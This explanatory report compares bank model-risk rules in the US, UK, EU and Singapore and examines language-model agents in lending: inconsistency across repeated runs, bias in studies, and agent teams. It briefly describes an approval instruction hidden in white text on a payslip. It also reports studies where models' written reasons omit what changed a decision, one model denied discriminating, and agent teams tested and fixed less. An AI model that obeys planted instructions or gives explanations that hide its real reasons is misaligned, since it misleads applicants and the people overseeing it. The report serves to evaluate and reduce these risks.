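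The new guidance covers the same broad stages as the old: model development, validation (an independent check that the model is sound), monitoring and governance. It also includes advice on models from suppliers. But the agencies have narrowed its scope. They define a model as "a complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The 2011 definition didn't include the word "complex". According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software that doesn't use such theories.

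Under this definition, the part of the decision engine that returned 0.12 in Marsh's refusal is plainly a model. The bankruptcy rule and the 40% limit on repayments probably aren't, so a bank could validate the model thoroughly and leave the rules out of the validation.

The omission is serious, because neither Bank of America's three-indicator fraud filter nor Wells Fargo's fee calculation would obviously count as a model. Banks still have to follow the law when they use simple software, and the CFPB and the OCC could penalise Bank of America without first deciding whether its filter was a model. But unlike validation, a penalty can come only after the harm.

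The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes itself as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Suppose Marsh's bank approves 1,800 loans a day, each for $9,000. That is about $5.9 billion a year, and if borrowers repay over four years, roughly $12 billion will be outstanding at any one time. A bank could therefore refuse 1,200 people a day and stay well below $30 billion. The agencies do say the guidance may be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models, which could include Marsh's.

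The guidance is also not binding. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". An examiner who finds an unvalidated credit model can't criticize the bank merely for departing from the guidance. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that she can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. Showing that takes more proof than a missing validation report.

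Some bankers doubt that the change will make much difference. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite being labelled guidance. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking questions. They may well do so, but the 2026 text gives a bank that doesn't want to comply a much better answer.

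The agencies also rescinded several older documents, including a 1997 OCC bulletin on examining credit scoring models. The OCC's handbook for examiners, *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management*, still has a section on automated credit approval.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted an assessment of whether its guidance on AI was "fit for the future". Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks have to confront the risks of such systems even if regulators find definitive guidance impractical.

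### The British definition is wider

The PRA's model risk principles, known as SS1/23, have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and how to handle a model's known weaknesses. The PRA wants each bank to make a senior manager responsible for the whole framework, which connects it to the personal accountability regime applied to Abarca.

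SS1/23 deals with rule-based methods that aren't models better than the American guidance does. The PRA asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of the framework to these methods if they are complex and have a material effect on business decisions. This could cover a large set of eligibility rules, but it might still miss a filter with three indicators because the filter isn't complex, even if it froze many accounts.

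The PRA also expects a bank to make sure that a supplier has validated its model to the bank's own standards, to validate the bank's own use of the model, and to monitor the results. SS1/23 applies only to banks with permission to use their own capital models, so a small lender with a highly automated decision engine may not be covered by these principles in the UK, just as it may not be covered by the guidance in the US.

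### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC partly filled the American gap on 4 November 2026, when it published a framework for examining banks' use of "super intelligence", announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The name is misleading, since no bank has to own anything cleverer than a person to come within it. An executive order that autumn introduced the term for what US law calls artificial intelligence, and the OCC uses it with that meaning. (The OCC also disclosed that it had prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the text.)

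The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Suppose Marsh's bank uses a generative model to read payslips and pass the incomes to the decision engine. An examiner might use the pillars like this:

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | The payslip reader |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may record an income, but not refuse anyone |
| Risk | What happens if its output is wrong | The engine may refuse a good applicant |
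| Control | What prevents unsafe or unauthorised actions | A person checks any income more than 10% away from the stated one |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | A named manager receives the error rate every week |
| Resilience | How the bank detects a failure, recovers and puts things right | Staff read payslips while the bank reruns past decisions |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | The reader finds the right income on test payslips |

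Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives more detail on several of these. Before launch, a bank may document who can use the system, which data it is allowed to use, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring rare events would matter for a payslip fault confined to one employer. Reports to management may include incidents, repayments to customers, and concentrations, such as heavy reliance on one supplier.

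OCC (2026) suggests ranking systems' risk by the potential consequences of a failure, the transfer of agency (how far the bank lets the system act on its behalf) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. It says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

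This ranking would put Marsh's embedded refusal well above the same 0.12 shown on a loan officer's screen, because the bank has left the whole decision to the engine. Bank of America's filter would also rank near the top, even though it is simple, because it could stop someone's entire income without further investigation.

It is less clear whether examiners would use the framework for such a filter at all. In a footnote, the OCC leaves conventional models to the April guidance and calls the new framework "more applicable to generative and agentic SI". A plain filter may therefore be too simple for the April guidance and not the main subject of the new framework. But the OCC's example includes a rules-based agent, which suggests that an examiner could apply the same reasoning to a filter anyway, and that would be sensible.

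The OCC's framework guides examiners and sets no requirements for banks, and it often uses words such as "may" and "could". According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the document to assess themselves. Many probably will, since it shows what an examiner may ask. Before it appeared, former Philadelphia Fed president Patrick Harker argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already had some of the tools they needed. The framework mostly fits that view, because the OCC wants examiners to treat AI as something that affects existing risks, such as credit and compliance, and not as a separate category of risk.

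### Better Markets' objections

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, argued that the OCC had not addressed the risk that a model rejects a creditworthy applicant without a clear reason, and had left banks to decide how AI affects fair lending (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

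The OCC's text covers explanations only briefly. Morrison Foerster's summary lists explainability among the factors for classifying a system. According to the summary, AI's complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain, but AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, which include ECOA's duty to give reasons. The summary contains no test for whether those reasons are accurate. An examiner could note that a bank produces reasons for every refusal without learning that a different comparison group would have produced different reasons.

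LeFlore's criticism would apply more strongly to the April guidance, which covers the conventional models that most lenders use to score applicants. The week before, Better Markets had also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models. American law already comes close to guaranteeing such explanations. Independent audits would be a new requirement, and would do more to show whether the explanations were true.

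His colleague Phillip Basil objected that the framework omits a basic principle, that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. In Morrison Foerster's account, the OCC does say that they "may establish an SI risk appetite", name accountable executives and receive information about important uses. But saying they may do these things is weaker than saying they are responsible. The framework supplements the OCC's existing work on governance, so boards keep any responsibility they already had. Basil is still right that one plain sentence would have helped, especially since the PRA tells British banks much the same thing.

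Basil also found the OCC inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC says examiners shouldn't treat it as one and a bank doesn't have to set a separate risk appetite for it, meaning a statement of how much of the risk it will accept, but the board may set one. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a separate risk appetite can be optional. But if losses from a faulty AI system are split among credit, compliance and operations, each may look small and no director may see the total. The OCC expressly avoids requiring banks to add them up.

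### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The European Union has chosen binding rules. In the AI Act, lawmakers classed the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk because people's access to housing, electricity or a telephone depends on credit, and because scoring can repeat old patterns of discrimination. A model that scores only companies is outside this class.

This heading also excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a fraud model that freezes the account containing someone's wages is not high-risk under it, although the freeze may hurt the account holder more than a refused loan. The Act doesn't cover simple rules written entirely by people either, because it defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs. Bank of America's filter would probably have been excluded on both grounds.

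The Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer of a system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses it. If Marsh's bank rents its model, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The provider must manage the system's risks, check the training data, write the technical documentation and instructions, and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. A bank that builds its own model has the duties of both provider and deployer.

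A bank can also become the provider of a system it bought, for example by putting its own name on it or modifying it substantially. Moving the cut-off from 8% to 10% would probably not be a substantial modification if the supplier had planned for clients to choose their own. Retraining the model on the bank's customer data might be, if the supplier's original assessment hadn't allowed for it. The contract should specify which changes the bank may make, because a data scientist could otherwise turn the bank into a provider unintentionally.

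Three articles bear most directly on Marsh:

- **Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve each loan decision, so monitoring with a working stop control can satisfy it.
- **Article 26** requires the bank to follow the instructions, give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. If the bank controls the input data, it has to make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.
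- **Article 86** lets a person ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision has to affect her significantly, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so it would apply even if a loan officer had read the score and made the decision. It also puts the duty to explain on the bank, whoever built the model, so Marsh wouldn't have to work out which company to ask. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. For an ordinary consumer loan, it may add little to the GDPR and the new Consumer Credit Directive. It could matter more for a mortgage, which that directive doesn't cover.

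Article 27 also requires a bank that deploys a credit scoring system to assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it, including which groups it could harm and what the bank will do if harm occurs. Few other duties in these regimes require a bank to consider the applicants a system might refuse before the system is in use.

None of this applies to credit scoring until 2 December 2027, the date set by the Digital Omnibus on AI. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably have no practical effect before then either. Systems already in use on that date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that launches a credit model in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged could stay outside the high-risk rules for years, though a model that nobody updates tends to get worse. The exemption may most benefit banks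 that make only small changes and can argue that none was significant.

### Singapore's guidelines

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all the financial institutions it supervises. They cover conventional machine learning, generative AI and agents in a single document, whereas the American agencies treat them separately. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for overseeing AI risk. Each firm would keep an inventory of its AI and have controls for fairness, explainability, human oversight, suppliers and monitoring, in proportion to the risk. Firms would have 12 months to adapt after MAS issued the final version.

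MAS would have firms rank each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Impact and reliance resemble the OCC's consequences and transfer of agency, but the OCC tells examiners not to rank systems by technical sophistication. The OCC's approach is better for judging how much harm a system could do, because a three-rule filter can freeze as many accounts as a neural network. But a complex model takes more work to test and explain, so a bank that ignored complexity could give its most opaque credit model the same checks as a scorecard.

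MAS guidelines aren't law, and a firm commits no offence by departing from them. But how well it follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk, and therefore how closely MAS supervises it. American banks have a written assurance that examiners won't criticise them solely for departing from the April guidance.

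## What changes when a language-model agent decides or acts?

The decision engine at Helen Marsh's bank takes the same steps for every applicant. An agent plans its own steps, so it may open different documents if it assesses the same person twice.

### One loan file, two systems

Suppose Marsh attached a payslip and a letter from the hospital to her application. The letter confirms that she has worked there since October 2022 and became permanent in March 2026. The engine has no field for letters, so it uses the 7 months from the form, calculates a default probability of 12% and refuses her. It would produce the same result every time it received the same data.

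An agent receives the file with an instruction to assess it under the bank's lending policy. It might fetch the bureau report, find that the payslip doesn't fit the form, open the letter, check the start date with a payroll service and approve the loan. That is roughly what the loan officer did by telephone. On a second run, it might find that Marsh uses 93% of her card limits and refuse her without opening the letter.

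A language model produces text a word or part of a word at a time, and the software usually picks each piece at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. Most of these picks affect only the wording, but if one changes which document the agent opens, the rest of the assessment can change too.

| | Decision engine | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Fixed fields | Fields, letters, payslips, replies from other systems |
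| Steps | The same for everyone | Chosen for each file |
| Second run on the same data | The same answer | Possibly a different answer |
| Source of the reasons | Calculation from the model and rules | Text that the model writes |
| An unusual fact, such as earlier temporary work for the same employer | Missed unless a field exists for it | Found if the agent looks |

An agent also reads text that the applicant supplies, which could include an instruction to approve the loan, hidden in white letters on a payslip. A false payslip can give a decision engine the wrong income, but the engine won't follow instructions written on it.

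### Running one application 100 times

The bank can measure an agent's inconsistency by giving it one borderline application 100 times. Each run starts with an empty memory and the same instructions, documents and date. The bank also saves the bureau's and payroll service's replies so that they can't change between runs, and disconnects the agent from the live loan system. For Marsh, the results might be:

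| | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened the hospital letter | 64 | 6 |
| Agent didn't open it | 3 | 27 |

The agent approves her 67 times and refuses her 33 times. The flip rate, the share of runs that differ from the most common answer, is 33%. If she applied twice, the chance of getting two different answers would be 2 × 0.67 × 0.33, or about 44%.

The table also shows that the main cause is failure to open the letter. If the bank made opening it compulsory and the proportions in the first row stayed the same, refusals would fall to about 9%.

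After 100 runs, the true flip rate for this file could still be anywhere from about 25% to 43%. Even if all 100 runs had produced the same decision, it could be almost 3%. The test also covers only one applicant. To estimate how often decisions flip across all its lending, the bank should run 1,000 different applications twice each and count the pairs with different decisions.

The bank could instead run the agent five times on each application and take a majority vote. At these rates, the bank would still refuse Marsh about 20% of the time, and it would have to choose which run's reasons to send her.

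### How consistent are the models?

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, ran a smaller version of this test on 32 real home equity credit applications. Small, downloadable Llama models could approve, refer or refuse each application, and Han ran each one five times. With a single call to the smallest model, 86% of runs gave the most common answer for that application, compared with 62% when ten agents passed reports to one another.

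The single model's most common answer was "approve" for all 32 applications, although a conventional credit model had refused 12 of them. This is a worse problem than the inconsistency measured by the 86%. When Han set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, the model gave identical answers every time and still approved every application. Because an agent can ignore the file and still be perfectly consistent, a bank should include some clear refusals and some clear approvals in its test.

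Larger models seem much more consistent. On 32 invented cases about credit, trading, money laundering and investment portfolios, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 departed from its most common answer in only one of 960 runs. In that run, a single late payment led it to refer a loan application that it should clearly have approved. Han warns against treating this as an error rate, and real borderline files may be harder than invented cases.

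*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) also found that most models' answers clustered tightly when researchers repeated a task 30 times. But tightly clustered answers can still fall on both sides of a cut-off. If a model's estimates for Marsh ranged from 7.5% to 8.5%, her bank would refer her in some runs and refuse her in others.

A bank that runs the model on its own computers can sometimes detect a fragile decision without repeating the run. The mortgage audit *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) makes a model choose between two one-letter answers and measures how strongly it favours each. A 55% preference for refusal would show that the decision was fragile. But the measurement covers only the final answer, so it would miss the effect of a letter the agent had not opened.

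An agent's decisions can also change when the supplier updates its model. Han gave the invented cases to four releases of Claude Opus over 185 days. The first two releases agreed on every case, but later ones matched the first on only about 29 cases in 32, and every changed answer was more cautious. Conventional models can change too: when Han refitted a simple credit model with more data, 23 of 1,937 decisions changed. But a bank can store the old formula and rerun it, which it can't do with a model that exists only on a supplier's servers.

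If many lenders rent the same model, an update could change decisions at all of them on the same day. US mortgage lending already depends on a few shared systems. According to Han, two systems handled between 78% and 90% of automated assessments in the six largest states each year from 2019 to 2023. These two belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

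### Language models as underwriters

For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues ran an experiment in April 2024 using six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications. They varied the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approving Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, suggested higher rates for Black applicants.

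A bank wouldn't normally put race in the file. When only names signalled race, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap shrank to 1.3 points. Telling the model to "use no bias" removed the approval gap in the main experiment and about 60% of the gap in rates.

Those models are now out of date, and the simple remedy has not worked reliably since. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 mortgage applications that lenders had refused. Each application appeared twice, once with figures for the actual neighbourhood and once with figures for a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three models refused the minority-area version more often. The largest gap was in New York, where one Llama model refused 54.7% of applications from mainly Hispanic areas but 34.0% of the same applications with the white area's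 figures.

The fourth model, from Mistral, made nearly the same decisions for both versions. But when it refused both, it tended to list more reasons for refusing the minority-area version. A bank that tested only approval rates would miss this, and two customers with identical finances could get different refusal letters. Instructions to avoid bias sometimes widened the gaps in decisions. They also widened the gap in how often the models gave "other" as a reason, which is the hardest reason to contest.

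These results probably overstate the risk at a careful bank, because the models' inputs included the percentage of minority residents, which should not be in a credit file. The models were also small.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result for lending. The researchers varied only the applicant's name, which suggested one of six combinations of race and gender, and found no consistent difference between the groups. Their main lending results cover a Claude Haiku model and a small Llama model. But they used only 12 loan profiles, so they could easily have missed a moderate gap, and each test was a single call to a model rather than a multi-step agent.

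The study's statistical correction may be more useful to banks than its result, because random variation can look like bias. An earlier draft compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two repeated runs. The first gap was 2.4 times as large, which the draft treated as substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers, so almost all of the apparent bias came from comparing six groups with two runs.

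Morla and colleagues also describe a 2025 hiring study by Karvonen and Marks that may explain why instructions against bias worked for GPT-4 Turbo and failed elsewhere. In that study, such instructions reduced bias on bare test files but stopped working when the files contained realistic detail. A bank should therefore test an agent on complete files, including letters and payslips.

### Does the written reasoning give the real reason?

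Bowen and colleagues found discrimination in GPT-4 Turbo's loan recommendations, but when they asked the model whether it would discriminate in assessing loans, it replied that it relied on objective criteria. An agent's explanation of a particular decision can be wrong in the same way, because the model generates the explanation as text and nothing forces that text to include what changed the decision.

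In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions in seven models, using 2,500 invented loan applications. Their software added or removed one detail at a time, recorded which decisions changed, and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned that detail.

Two applications given to Claude Sonnet 4 differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model refused one, giving the debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other, explaining that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Over the full set of such pairs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

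Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points, mostly without citing gender. One of Google's Gemma models favoured applicants whose files suggested good English by 4.8 points. Training a model to reason at length before answering did not seem to reduce unstated influences, since one model trained this way had as many as a similar model without that training.

These gaps are small, and they don't all run in the direction that Bowen and colleagues found. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured ethnic minorities, whereas two earlier Claude models had disadvantaged Black applicants. A bank therefore can't assume that a test of last year's model describes the current one. (Favouring applicants because of their ethnicity or religion also breaks US lending law.)

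The omissions matter for refusal letters, because an American bank must give the principal reasons it actually used. It shouldn't copy the agent's explanation into Marsh's letter without testing it. If the agent cites her card balances, the bank can rerun her file 100 times with a balance of 1,000 instead of 4,650. A fall in refusals from 33 to 5 would show that the balances mattered, but if refusals stayed near 33, a letter giving that reason would be misleading. The bank can test only the changes it thinks of, so it might disprove the stated reason without finding the real one.

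The agent approved Marsh in 67 of the 100 runs with the same file, so a refusal would be partly due to chance. Even an accurate list of reasons for refusing her would therefore be incomplete, and none of the sample refusal forms has a box for chance.

Fluent explanations might also weaken human review. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,700 decision-makers across industries, commissioned by the software company SAS. Their top reason for overriding an AI was that it had not explained its answer well enough. They gave this reason more than twice as often as they said the answer was wrong. People who override for that reason may accept a wrong answer if it comes with a persuasive explanation.

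### What banks use and what they expect

Banks mostly use agents to support staff so far, as the Bank of England's 2026 survey showed. EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* also reports that banks are concentrating on internal uses. It cites an American Banker survey, commissioned by the AI company SoundHound AI, in which 18% of banking leaders said their bank was deploying agents and 33% said it was running pilots.

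Some uses are closer to customers. Han reports that JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard are deploying multi-agent systems for wealth management and for purchases that an agent starts. Mortgage firms have begun to use agents alongside loan officers, according to *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Agarwal and colleagues report that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems.

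*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 76% of 300 banking leaders surveyed in 31 countries expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. Most (82%) said their organisations already used generative AI in decision-making, and 41% said their organisations used agents. The research firm FT Longitude conducted the survey with SAS and Microsoft.

The same survey found weak controls. Only 18% had fully operational governance processes for AI, 42% had no defined kill switch for models that cross preset limits, and 92% said at least one language model had been developed or was running outside formal governance. Yet 63% would use a model they couldn't explain if it performed better than one they could.

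SAS sells software for managing risk and AI, and Microsoft sells AI services, so both benefit if banks believe they need more AI and better control of it. The 76% is also hard to interpret, because Marsh's refusal was already an autonomous credit decision made without a language model. Some of the leaders may have had conventional engines in mind rather than agents that decide on loans.

### Teams of agents

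A bank might divide a loan file among several agents, with one reading the payslips, another checking the credit bureau report and a third writing the recommendation. Each could do its part correctly while none checked whether the salary on the payslip was paid into the applicant's account.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of failure in tasks outside banking. In one, Claude models had to write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on cost, and no solution could meet both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

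The team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 36 with Claude Opus 4.7, and only 1 to 5 with the two least capable models. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

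The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, so they found fewer dangerous results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the news results less well.

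Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, which is a warning for banks that plan to use AI to monitor AI. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. In a team of agents processing loans, that agent would compare the payslip, the form and the bank statements, and could stop the application if they did not match. A bank would need to test this remedy on loan files, since the study covered only Claude models and included no loan decisions.

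Adding agents can also change a bank's lending policy by accident. Han gave the 32 invented financial cases to a single small model and to a team of ten agents using the same model, both at temperature zero. Each always gave the same verdict when a case was repeated, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32. A bank that switches between these designs should therefore test the new one as carefully as a new credit model.

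### Let the agent gather and the engine decide

A bank can get much of an agent's benefit without letting it decide. The agent reads the documents and fills in a fixed set of facts, the engine applies the model, rules and cut-offs to them, and the agent drafts the letter from the engine's reason codes. For Marsh's job, the agent might record this:

```
{
  "field": "months_in_job",
  "value": 48,
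  "source": "hospital_letter.pdf, page 1",
  "text": "employed here since October 2022",
  "conflict": "application form gives 7"
}
```

As the simplified formula showed earlier, 48 months is enough for the engine to approve her.

With this division of labour, the same facts always produce the same decision, so the bank can replay it. The reasons come from a model that the bank can analyse. US guidance on model risk covers that model, although that guidance excludes agents. The agent needs permission only to read documents and fill in fields, so an instruction hidden on a payslip can't directly approve a loan. An ordinary program can also check that the agent's letter contains the engine's reasons and figures and no others.

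The main weakness is that a wrong fact can still determine the outcome. If the agent doesn't open the letter, it records 7 months, and the engine refuses Marsh as reliably as before. The bank therefore still needs the repeat-run test, but should use it to count how often each recorded fact changes. Facts are easier to check than decisions, because the letter gives the correct start date, while nobody can look up Marsh's true chance of default.

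Small error rates add up across a file. If an agent reads each of ten facts correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, about 18% of files will contain at least one mistake. At 3,000 applications a day, that is about 550 files. Current agents may do worse on difficult work. Toles and colleagues tested models on mortgage origination with many unusual cases, and the best scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong answers and missed ones. The models also showed bias in how foreign they considered applicants with non-English names. If an agent then asked those applicants for more documents, it could treat them unfairly before the engine received any facts.

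Many factual errors won't change the decision, so the bank can concentrate on those that would. When two sources conflict, the engine can calculate the result with each value. For Marsh, 7 months leads to a refusal and 48 to an approval, so a loan officer should read the letter. If a tenth of the 3,000 daily files contain a conflict and a fifth of those conflicts would change the decision, officers have 60 files to check each day, enough work for two people. This method catches only the conflicts that the agent records. The bank should therefore make the agent open every document on a fixed list, and have staff reread a random sample of the files in which it found nothing wrong.
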